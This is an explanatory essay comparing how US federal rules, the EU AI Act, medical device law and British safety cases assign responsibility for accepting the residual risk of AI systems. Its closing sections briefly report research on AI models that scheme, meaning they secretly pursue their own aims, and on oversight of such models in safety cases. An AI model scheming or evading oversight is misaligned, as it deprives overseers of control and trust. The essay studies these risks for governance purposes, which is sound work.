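The memorandum lets each agency choose who signs. It tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level", and to adopt policies that let agency heads delegate this responsibility so that "swift action is possible". OMB also encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for what the AI is supposed to achieve.

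There is a reasonable case for this, since the manager of a claims office probably understands a bad fraud flag better than an executive in Washington does. But the manager may also need the tool to clear a backlog, and would then benefit from a decision that puts claimants at risk. A junior manager could also find it hard to refuse a tool that the head of the agency had already announced, and OMB's text doesn't protect an official who refuses.

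Only a much more senior official, the agency's chief AI officer, may waive a minimum practice, and the officer can't delegate this power. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with its justification, subject to other laws and policies. The officer must also confirm each year that the waiver is still valid.

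The benefits agency would need its chief AI officer's approval to skip testing, and it would have to explain the decision publicly. But if it ran the test and found that the tool wrongly flagged 1 in 50 honest claimants, a much less senior official could accept that error rate. The memorandum doesn't require the agency to publish the acceptance or the name of the official who signed it, so the public could learn more about a skipped test than about a known error rate.

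An agency can also decide that a use on OMB's list isn't high-impact. An official must document the reasons and notify the chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision, and the agency must publish a summary. If the decision stands, the use no longer requires a signature.

Pilots are also exempt from the minimum practices, though the agency must still apply them where practicable. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot, which has to be limited in scale and duration, but OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice, but only "when possible". A claimant whose file the AI scores in the background may never interact with it, and so might not get that choice.

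Except in pilot programs, people affected by AI-enabled decisions should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't rely on it alone to challenge a missing signature. It doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its rules on high-impact AI.

OMB keeps this process separate from the authorization to operate. The benefits tool therefore needs one acceptance for its security and privacy risks and another for the effects of its use. Two officials could each sign for the part of the risk they understand well, without anyone accepting the combined risk.

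Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices, and must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Inventories and audits can show how many agencies have the required records. The requirements could change quickly, since M-25-21 replaced an earlier OMB memorandum, M-24-10, and a later one could replace it.

### The dispute over speed

M-25-21's push for delegation reflects a wider complaint that federal approvals take too long. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the authorization to operate as a slow, duplicative process and a major barrier to getting commercial AI to the military.

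Carroll follows a hypothetical program manager who wants to supply an AI-controlled drone swarm to the Air Force, Army and Navy. The manager first has to find an authorizing official with power over that kind of system, and no central directory lists them. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen such officials, with differing paperwork. Some are responsible for hundreds of systems and have only a handful of staff. After the Air Force finally approves the drones, reuse becomes what Carroll calls "replication with extra steps", because an Army official objects to the file's format and to how the assessors tested the drones, and the manager prepares another file.

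Delaying authorization can also be dangerous. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of faulty software while fixes were waiting for authorization. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish that earlier approval would have saved them. But it does show a gap in the rules, which make an authorizing official answerable for a security breach but don't require anyone to sign for the harm that a delay might cause.

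Carroll searched public and internal government sources for baseline figures on how long authorization takes and found none, either for the whole process or for its stages. Program managers tend to count from the contract award, whereas authorizing officials count from the arrival of a complete file. One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found that authorization took as long as 36 months, but so small a sample from a single firm can't give a typical figure for the government.

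Carroll's evidence suggests that some approvals are poorly judged, which matters more than the delays when assessing what a signature is worth. Some programs go "authorizing official shopping", looking for any official willing to take them on. The lack of a directory encourages them to favour those with a reputation for asking for less. Officials who don't know a technology well may treat a familiar-looking file as a sign of good security, and assessors may not understand the AI they are checking. Workload probably makes this worse. An official with 300 systems, each due for renewal every three years, would have to make about two decisions a week on top of any new requests.

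Defenders of the role point out that the military separates security approval from purchasing so that cost and schedule don't override security. Authorizing officials often blame delays on incomplete files from contractors, and agencies told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that cloud suppliers frequently lacked complete documentation. Officials may also insist on every safeguard before approval because they fear that a program will stop improving its security once it has permission to run.

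Carroll criticizes the process but, like its defenders, wants to keep assessment before use. The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, had recommended dropping compliance checks before authorization. Carroll objects that a financial penalty can't undo the harm after an unassessed system has exposed sensitive data. The defenders are right about this, and a shortage of officials is a better reason to hire more of them than to remove the decision.

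Some reforms change what the official accepts. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained a continuous authorization, which approves the process for developing and testing software instead of each version. Programmers can then release a security fix without waiting for another signature. But the official accepts the risk of versions nobody has written yet, which is hard to reconcile with ISO's definition of acceptance as an informed decision about a particular risk. The approach depends on good monitoring, which Carroll finds programs rarely achieve.

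Carroll would go further and let one official approve a system for use across the military if it belongs to a defined class and meets published security requirements. AI tools would continually attack the system to find weaknesses. Nuclear command systems and some other high-risk equipment would be excluded. The drone manager would not need a second file, but the Army's official would no longer decide whether the Army could use the system, a decision that NIST's authorization to use preserves. That trade-off seems fair for an office calendar but is harder to justify for drones, because the same weakness can pose a much larger risk in a different mission.

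None of this gives more influence to the people who will use the system. Carroll notes that military instructions don't formally recognise operational users in the authorization process, even though unreliable software may endanger them more often than cyberattacks do. By contrast, a user representative would have to agree before anyone accepted a serious risk of the same drone swarm crashing.

Congress has already given officials an incentive to decide sooner, though not necessarily to decide well. Section 1521 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires department-wide deadlines, a way to appeal against delays, and written reasons when approvals stall. It also requires biannual reports to Congress on authorizations, denials and the qualifications of the workforce. If the department reports the figures fully, they could show how often its authorizing officials refuse authorization.

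## EU law and product certification

In the European Union, the company that develops a high-risk AI system decides whether to accept a risk, while US federal rules give that decision to an official at the agency that will use the system. The difference comes from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that builds on EU product-safety law, which requires the maker of a lift or a toy to show that the product meets safety requirements before selling it.

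Some high-risk systems are parts of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts. Others serve purposes that the Act lists, including hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Most AI falls into neither group. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission (2025) cites an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act, so the Act would not require their developers to judge the remaining risk.

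### The developer's judgement

Under the EU AI Act's provision on risk management (European Commission, *Article 9*), a company that sells software for ranking university applicants must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add safeguards where it can't eliminate a risk, and give universities information and, where appropriate, training. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable".

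The EU AI Act doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Article 17 requires the company to set out the responsibilities of its management and staff, so someone should be assigned this decision. But the company could assign it to a sales director whose bonus depends on the launch, because the Act doesn't require the person deciding to be independent or free to refuse.

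Article 9 requires the company to test the software against thresholds set beforehand, but the company also chooses those thresholds. One company could accept wrongly rejecting 1% of qualified applicants and a competitor 5%, and Article 9 has no rule for deciding which is right.

Article 9 also doesn't require the company to publish its judgement. Under *Recital 65*, one of the Act's explanatory passages, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company should "document and explain the choices made" and involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant". A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself. The Commission's original proposal included a sentence, reproduced in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023), that would have required developers to communicate residual risks to the "user", the proposal's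 word for the operator. The final Article 9 omits that sentence.

Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design or technical information. Read literally, this excludes any risk that nobody can reasonably reduce in those ways, even though applicants would still bear it. A court might read the provision more broadly because the developer must also judge the overall risk.

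### What passes to the operator

*CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of Articles 6 to 49 from before the Act's July 2026 amendment, contains the rules that link the developer's duties to the operator's. Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and measures for human oversight. Under Article 26, the university must follow those instructions, monitor the software, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the university has reason to think the software presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities.

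Human oversight is therefore often a transferred control. When the developer judges the residual risk, it can count on university staff to catch bad rankings, but the university decides how many applications each of them reads in a day. The Act gives the developer a reason to check this assumption. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a busy doctor who relies too heavily on an AI diagnosis, and treats this as a misuse that the developer should foresee. On that reading, the developer in the allergy example could not simply have assumed that clinicians would catch 90% of omissions, though it might still have responded with only a warning in the manual.

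The university never has to judge the residual risk acceptable. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private operators to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain systems, but it doesn't require them to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

That gap matters because the operator controls the scale of use. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a chapter of the training course *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection*, points out that an error rate may be acceptable at a thousand outputs a day but not at a million. Operators must report serious incidents to the developer, which must then fix the system. But gradual growth in use isn't an incident, so the developer might learn of it only if its own monitoring covers how many people the system affects.

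### What a certificate covers

Under EU law, a notified body is an outside organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to check products. Many high-risk AI systems will never go to one. The AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them, including education, employment, public benefits, policing and migration, developers assess their own systems under Article 43. In the eighth, biometrics (such as facial recognition), developers may do so only if they have applied the relevant official standards. AI in regulated products goes through the procedure that already applies to the product.

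When a notified body takes part, it examines the developer's quality system and technical documents, including the description of how the developer manages risk. It can ask for more tests or refuse a certificate, so it could well stop a system whose developer had no good grounds for its judgement about the risk. But it doesn't take over the risk, because Article 47 keeps the developer responsible for meeting the Act's requirements.

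The same article requires every developer of a high-risk system to issue a declaration of conformity, with the name and job title of the person who signs it. That person is the Act's closest equivalent to an official who accepts the remaining risks. However, the signer vouches for compliance, and could be a compliance manager who has never seen the rate of wrongful rejections.

### The precedent in medical devices

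Article 9 closely resembles how medical device manufacturers manage risk, usually under the international standard ISO 14971. At a company that makes software to find fractures in X-rays, for example, top management first sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The company turns this policy into criteria in a written plan before it knows the test results, which makes it harder to relax them after a bad result. It then compares the residual risk of each hazard, such as a missed hip fracture, with those criteria.

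If a risk is unacceptable and the company cannot practicably reduce it further, the company can still try to show that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. Otherwise it must change the device or its intended use, or abandon the device. The company also weighs the overall residual risk against the device's benefits. Before sale, people with appropriate authority review the whole process, and the risk management plan must identify them. The company then tells users about the significant residual risks.

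ISO 14971 is therefore more specific than Article 9 about who reviews the decision and what users are told. However, the manufacturer still sets the criteria for acceptable risk, and the "user" may be a radiographer rather than the patient.

EU medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount that in 2010 the Commission objected to a version of the risk management standard ISO 14971 that let manufacturers consider cost. ISO then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". Notified bodies reported confusion about where a manufacturer could stop, and some consultants advised clients to put their cost calculations in a separate document. The strict rule could therefore produce a misleading file, which recorded that the manufacturer had done everything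 possible but left out the budget that had determined where it stopped.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted the AI Act to include a test of reasonableness, so that developers would have to give their real reasons. They suggested a rule from British safety law that excuses a company from a precaution only if the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The final Act kept the European Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" but dropped its proposal that developers "reasonably" judge the risk acceptable. Teichmann still reads the gross-disproportion test into Article 9(5), which would make the provision workable. This reading has some support, because Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can "reasonably" reduce. But the article doesn't mention gross disproportion, and a court could disagree with Teichmann.

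Even if Teichmann is right, the test only determines when a developer can stop adding safeguards. The remaining risk might still be too high, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino note. Device law addresses this by requiring the remaining risk to be weighed against the benefit to patients, whereas Article 9 doesn't mention benefits.

### Acceptable risk to a right

This approach is harder to apply to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman's study of the draft Act, contrasts measurable threats of physical harm with violations of rights, which are "difficult to quantify". In a post on a standards forum, *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, Prinzie observes that methods for setting an acceptable level of risk are lacking and asks for them. Prinzie gives the example of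 an AI system that wrongly refuses a student a place. The refusal may infringe the student's right to education, and the system's benefits typically can't make up for that.

With a good enough sample, the company can measure how the admissions software's error rate differs between groups, but the measurement doesn't show whether a difference is acceptable. Suppose the software assesses 5,000 qualified applicants and wrongly rejects 100 of them, or 2%. If the company had set a limit of 3%, the software would pass. But suppose 500 of those applicants have a disability, and the software wrongly rejects 30 of them (6%), compared with 70 of the other 4,500 (about 1.6%). Teichmann argues that systematic discrimination would probably make the residual risk unacceptable, whatever the overall error rate, because it conflicts with a legal right. That seems correct for a gap of this size, but it doesn't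 settle what to do about a gap of half a percentage point that might be due to chance.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino think a judgement is possible but doubt that developers should make it alone. Developers gain from resolving doubts in favour of lower costs, and engineers have no public mandate to trade one person's rights against another's convenience. Deferring to the "state of the art" would not help much either, if that means what leading companies do. They cite Google, which announced in early 2023, under competition from OpenAI, that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept. They want regulators to guide the judgement and affected groups to contribute to it. Parliament had proposed mentioning outside stakeholders in the article, but the final text mentions them only in the recital.

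### The unfinished standard

Much of the detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's *Official Journal* cites a standard, authorities presume that a developer who follows it complies with the part of the Act it covers. The standard for Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), is still a draft.

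The draft follows ISO 14971 closely. It makes management responsible for a policy on acceptability criteria and requires the developer to keep a risk management file and evaluate each residual risk, then the overall residual risk. According to VDE, a German engineering association, developers must follow the usual ranking of safeguards, with information and training last. They may not sell a system whose overall residual risk is unacceptable. If it is acceptable, they describe the residual risks in the instructions for use. This disclosure would restore much of what the final Act left out.

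The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work out such levels over time, but the draft leaves this to developers. This is reasonable, because a single level could hardly suit both exam marking and power grids. The draft's definitions, reproduced in a catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, describe an acceptable risk as one that is accepted "based on the current values of society". A developer would have to work out what those values are, and the draft describes consulting affected people as useful for this.

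The same definitions count any interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person suffers no loss or never finds out. They also distinguish absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights such as privacy, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. It is hard to see how a developer could accept a known interference with an absolute right. For a qualified right, the developer could use the legal tests for when a limit is justified. An annex gives non-binding guidance on setting criteria for rights.

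Choices like these are partly political. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, said the standards bodies have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights as well as technical ones. Her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, called for more openness about how they make these choices.

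The draft is not yet final. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that Germany's public consultation on it ended only on 11 November, and iTeh Standards lists a publication date of 30 March 2027. That date could slip, since a companion standard on quality management failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The companion standard has since become the first harmonised standard under the Act, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported in October. An exceptional measure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lets a draft that does well in consultation skip the final vote, but comments then wait for the next version.

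### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. They can show compliance by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice, which calls for a much fuller account of risk acceptance than Article 9 does.

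A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must define in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It usually does this with measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model hasn't reached. One tier might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The developer then compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. It may continue developing the model or release it only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

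The developer explains its decision to accept the remaining risks in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The report must say why the risks are acceptable, what conditions would invalidate that reasoning, how the developer reached its decision, and whether outsiders contributed. This covers most of what an acceptance record needs. But the developer defines its own risk tiers, so it could set the critical tier well above what its next model can do. The main check on this is that the AI Office can question the developer's choice.

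DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, explains that developers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and describe the allocation in their safety frameworks. It found that this part of the Code needed more clarification than the accompanying measures on resources and risk culture. In the Code, owning a risk means managing it, and a company could give that job to one executive while another decides on release.

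### Which records anyone can inspect

The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers. However, a July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

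| Document | Required from | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management file for a medical device that uses AI | Already required under device law | Authorities, and the notified body if one takes part |
| Model report under the Code of Practice | Already expected of developers that signed | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Risk management documents under Article 9 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities on request, and the notified body if one takes part |
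| Instructions for use and declaration of conformity | December 2027 or August 2028 | The operator receives the instructions; for many listed uses, both documents go into a public EU database |

As of December 2026, no authority can demand the admissions company's Article 9 file, because the company doesn't yet need one. It may never need one for its current product, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by a later deadline.

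Comparable records already exist mainly for medical devices, but most of the records are confidential. Under device law, only implants and devices in the highest risk class need a public summary that covers residual risks, and most diagnostic software is in neither group. The developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

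Once the high-risk duties apply, a rejected applicant could look up the admissions software in the EU database, read about its known risks and find out who signed the declaration. The database would not show what rate of wrongful rejections the company had decided to accept, or why.

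## Safety cases as records of accepted risk

In Britain, regulators in several industries expect a safety case, in which an organisation argues from evidence that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction in the nuclear industry to 1965. It later spread to railways, military aircraft, health care and high-rise buildings, and some AI developers now refer to it in their safety policies.

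### From a hazard to a decision

In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) set out a plan for a safety case for AI software at the Welsh Ambulance Service. The software listens to emergency calls and alerts the call handler to signs of a cardiac arrest. Without it, call handlers miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests.

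A safety case starts with a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong. One entry might be that the software misses a cardiac arrest and the call handler, reassured by the lack of an alert, misses it too. The entry gives the possible harm, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether anyone still has to act. The developer then turns the hazards into requirements. For example, the software must handle calls in Welsh as well as English, although there are few Welsh calls about cardiac arrests to train it on.

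The argument links these requirements to evidence. Its top claim is that the service is acceptably safe with the software in use. That claim rests on narrower ones, for example that the software recognises a cardiac arrest during a call in Welsh, and each narrower claim rests on test results. A reader who doubts the top claim can trace it to the weakest test.

The argument also has to cover how people use the software. Sujan and colleagues describe a Danish trial in which similar software recognised cardiac arrests better than call handlers did, but call handlers who received its alerts did not do significantly better than those who didn't. Anyone who based a safety case on the software's accuracy alone would have claimed a benefit that patients did not get.

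Someone then has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains. In Britain this is the duty holder, the person or organisation with the legal duty to control the risk. Feakins and colleagues describe the choice as accepting the risk or spending more to reduce it. The Ministry of Defence's (2019) risk management process separates risk acceptance from estimating and reducing the risk, so even a well-argued safety case doesn't show that anyone decided to accept the risk. Developers and regulators usually negotiate what counts as "acceptably safe", so Sujan and colleagues wanted the safety case at least to make the risk explicit.

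### When the duty holder can stop spending

Under British law, duty holders generally have to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, traces the test to a 1949 judgment against the National Coal Board. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the duty holder must adopt a safeguard unless the money, time or trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. For example, spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it only spared five workers bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

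UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry summary of HSE's views, turns the test into a formula. A duty holder can leave out a safeguard if:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

HSE has no fixed value for the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

Suppose the hospital in the allergy example is considering software that checks every signed note against the pharmacy's allergy list, at a cost of £60,000 a year. It would catch 80 of the 100 unsafe notes that get past clinicians each year. Suppose also that 1 in 100 unsafe notes leads to a serious reaction, and that the hospital values preventing one at £50,000. (These figures are invented, and the factor of 2 comes from the nuclear industry.)

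benefit = 80 × 1/100 × £50,000 = £40,000 a year

cost ÷ benefit = £60,000 ÷ £40,000 = 1.5

The software costs more than it saves, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify buying it. The British test would still require the hospital to buy it, because 1.5 is below 2.

The answer changes if the hospital relies on the developer's assumption that clinicians catch 90% of omissions. Only 20 unsafe notes would then get past them, and the software would catch 16. The benefit falls to £8,000 and the ratio rises to 7.5, so the hospital could refuse to buy the software. This untested assumption makes the risk look small and the safeguard look too expensive. HSE recommends varying the assumptions to see whether the answer changes, and it does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to be the only argument.

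The Ministry of Defence notes that HSE ignores the duty holder's size and finances, so a hospital could not argue that it was short of money. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, if a safeguard transfers risk to other people, the duty holder must subtract the added risk from the safeguard's benefit. For example, if checking notes took a pharmacist away from another ward, the added risk to patients there would count against the check. For a new technology with no established good practice, the duty holder should follow existing practice as far as it applies and then consider what else would reduce the risk.

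Passing the test doesn't make the remaining risk tolerable, and the same is true of the similar rule that Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted in the EU's AI Act. HSE treats tolerability as a related but broader issue, and warns that harm will sometimes occur even when a duty holder has done everything reasonably practicable.

### Two safety cases for one system

In England's National Health Service (NHS), a standard called DCB0129 requires the developer of a health IT system to write a safety case for the product. A second standard, DCB0160, requires each hospital or other care organisation to write its own for the product in use. If 50 hospitals bought the same note-writing tool, there should be 51 safety cases.

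A transferred control passes from the developer's safety case to the hospital's. In *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, Shahidipour (2026), a clinical lead at NHS England, explains that the developer must give the hospital its safety case report, including any safeguards it leaves to the hospital. The hospital then assesses how it will use the system, identifies additional local hazards such as a change in workflow, and plans how to carry out the transferred controls. Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in risk management, who reviews and signs off its safety case.

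| | Developer, under DCB0129 | Hospital, under DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | The product as designed | The product on its own wards |
| Who signs | The developer's clinical safety officer | The hospital's clinical safety officer |
| Hazard log entry for the allergy tool (invented) | The tool omits an allergy from 1 in 2,000 notes, so clinicians must review every note | Clinicians catch half of the omissions, so the pharmacy will check a monthly sample |

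This arrangement addresses the main fault in the allergy example, because DCB0160 requires the hospital to assess for itself whether its clinicians can do the checking. But if only the hospital's managers can stop the launch, the clinical safety officer's signature is professional advice, and someone else still has to accept the risk.

Approval from a national body doesn't relieve the developer or the deploying organisation of its responsibility. NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* covers a technical guide for software that supports clinical decisions. NHS Digital's clinical safety group endorsed the project's approach but stated that this "does not result in a transfer of risk" to the group. The risk stayed with the developer and the organisations that used the software.

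A hospital can also end up adopting the developer's judgement as its own. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* helps hospitals write a safety case for the company's digital consent software. It lists hazards, such as a consent form that staff can't see in the main patient record, and leaves space for the controls the hospital must carry out. It includes a ready-made conclusion that all the hazards are acceptable or tolerable, so "no further mitigation is required at this time".

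The hospital can change the template's wording, but if a busy safety officer leaves the conclusion as it is, the supplier, Concentric, has in effect written the hospital's acceptance of the remaining risk before anyone has assessed the wards. The template does save work, and Concentric knows its product better than any hospital does.

### What the NHS standards leave out

The two standards don't cover all medical AI. Shahidipour explains that they apply to software that forms part of a health IT system, such as a drug-interaction checker in an electronic prescribing system. They exclude standalone medical device software and software embedded in a physical device, such as an X-ray machine. A standalone program that finds fractures would fall outside them. Its developer would normally follow ISO 14971, which doesn't require developers to share their risk management files with the hospital.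 A hospital could therefore have very different records for two AI tools that are equally dangerous to patients.

NHS England held 11 focus groups on two clinical risk management standards between January and July 2025, with developers, care providers and clinical safety officers. Its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that all the groups found important gaps in the standards, including the governance of AI. They wanted stronger monitoring after launch and thought the existing ways of enforcing the standards were insufficient. They still supported mandatory standards and thought none of the alternatives was an adequate replacement.

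NHS England then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. According to the trade publication HTN, it asked whether to adopt other risk management standards instead, whether the existing ones should apply to medical devices, and whether to add cybersecurity requirements. NHS England has promised to report on the responses and its proposed approach to revising the standards. It expects to revise some guidance and templates quickly, but other changes will take longer.

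The standards' legal force may change more than their content. NHS England calls them mandatory, but health bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with information standards, which took effect in July 2025. It extended that duty to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England says future versions are likely to use these powers. Until then, the standards alone are weak evidence that a particular hospital has a safety case, and counts of actual safety cases are more informative.

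### Safety cases for finished AI models

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have borrowed the method. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on severe risks. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority in 2024. Feakins and colleagues welcome this interest but argue that AI researchers have left out much of what makes a safety case useful.

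In their view, the typical AI safety case justifies a finished model. The developer trains the model, tests it for dangerous abilities, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing serious. Aircraft engineers would not rely on that argument, because an engine's safety comes from careful decisions during its design and manufacture, and successful tests are only part of the evidence. An equivalent AI safety case would begin before training, with choices such as whether to filter information about biological weapons out of the training data, and continue until the developer withdrew the model from use.

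Feakins and colleagues describe the duty holder's decision to accept risk as "implicit" in the safety documents that AI developers publish. They mention a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. They suggest that the remaining scheming may be part of the residual risk that the developer accepted. A reader can't tell from this who at the company accepted it, on what conditions or for how long.

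Feakins and colleagues report a partial defence of researchers who write AI safety cases. Joshua Clymer and colleagues deliberately focused their influential 2024 framework on deployment decisions and said that developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute discuss some steps during development, including a separate safety case for the first stage of training, and acknowledge many open problems. Feakins and colleagues reply that separate safety cases can obscure how decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

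A new field can reasonably start by writing safety cases at release, when many more people become exposed to the risk. But if a choice of training data created the danger, a safety case written just before release comes too late for the cheapest remedy, which is to change the data before training. The duty holder would then have to accept the risk, add filters or pay to train the model again.

The British test is also hard to apply to the most extreme risks. Feakins and colleagues note that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make a risk infinite. They suggest the test helps because it lets a duty holder stop adding safeguards when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But if the harm is infinite, any safeguard that makes it even slightly less likely has an infinite benefit, so no cost can be disproportionate. Under the test, the duty holder could never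 stop unless someone first put a finite value on the catastrophe.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more basic objection in 2011. She argued that a team that has to show a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe, and said there was little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Defenders of safety cases also recognize the danger, and use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve a decision already made. An official review found this fault in the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft.

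Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has made a similar criticism of safety cases for frontier AI. Greenblatt thinks they worsen people's reasoning, and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence about risks. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves collecting such evidence from the start of development. Their reply is most convincing when engineers keep the hazard log from the beginning, because a team that writes its safety case the week before a launch has a strong incentive to find the system safe.

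Another reply is to make the search for objections part of the method. Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires authors to look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and to record any doubts that remain. This directly addresses Leveson's concern, but a developer in a hurry could still fill the list with easily answered objections.

### What the decision-maker understands

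Even a sound safety case doesn't show that the person who signed it understood it. Bloomfield and others address this gap in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that people under time pressure will use AI to produce safety cases that look coherent but that nobody really understands.

One proposal is for the decision-maker to write a "personal understanding statement", claiming that they understand enough to make a particular decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision itself, and why the organisation is considering this decision and not an alternative. The decision-maker should be able to explain each one, follow its reasoning, predict the effect of a change, find weaknesses, and say how the case would have to change to support the decision.

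No executive can master every detail, so the statement separates what the decision-maker understands directly from what they take on trust. They must explain why they trust someone else's understanding. They also list what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. A gap can remain if the decision does not depend on it. Otherwise, the decision-maker must close it, justify relying on someone else, or treat it as a reason not to decide.

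In the allergy example, the catch rate would have been such a gap. Listing it would have made it much harder for the medical director to justify signing.

### The robotics company trial

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The agent might make mistakes or scheme, and a fault in its code could injure someone years later. Four team members played the roles of safety expert and decision-maker over 12 weeks.

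Barrett and colleagues began with a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming when Google used it internally. This was little help to RobotCorp. Barrett and colleagues took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, 100 times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. The argument also relied on Google's own oversight of the model, which customers do not receive with the product. In effect, oversight was a control transferred to RobotCorp, but nobody had written it for RobotCorp to carry out.

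Barrett and colleagues found that frontier AI developers do not provide safety cases that customers can build into their own. They recommend that developers state the conditions under which a model is safe to use, what the customer must do, and how the model can fail. English hospitals already have a right to much of this information for health IT systems covered by DCB0129. A company that builds robots with a general-purpose model has to work out the safeguards largely by itself.

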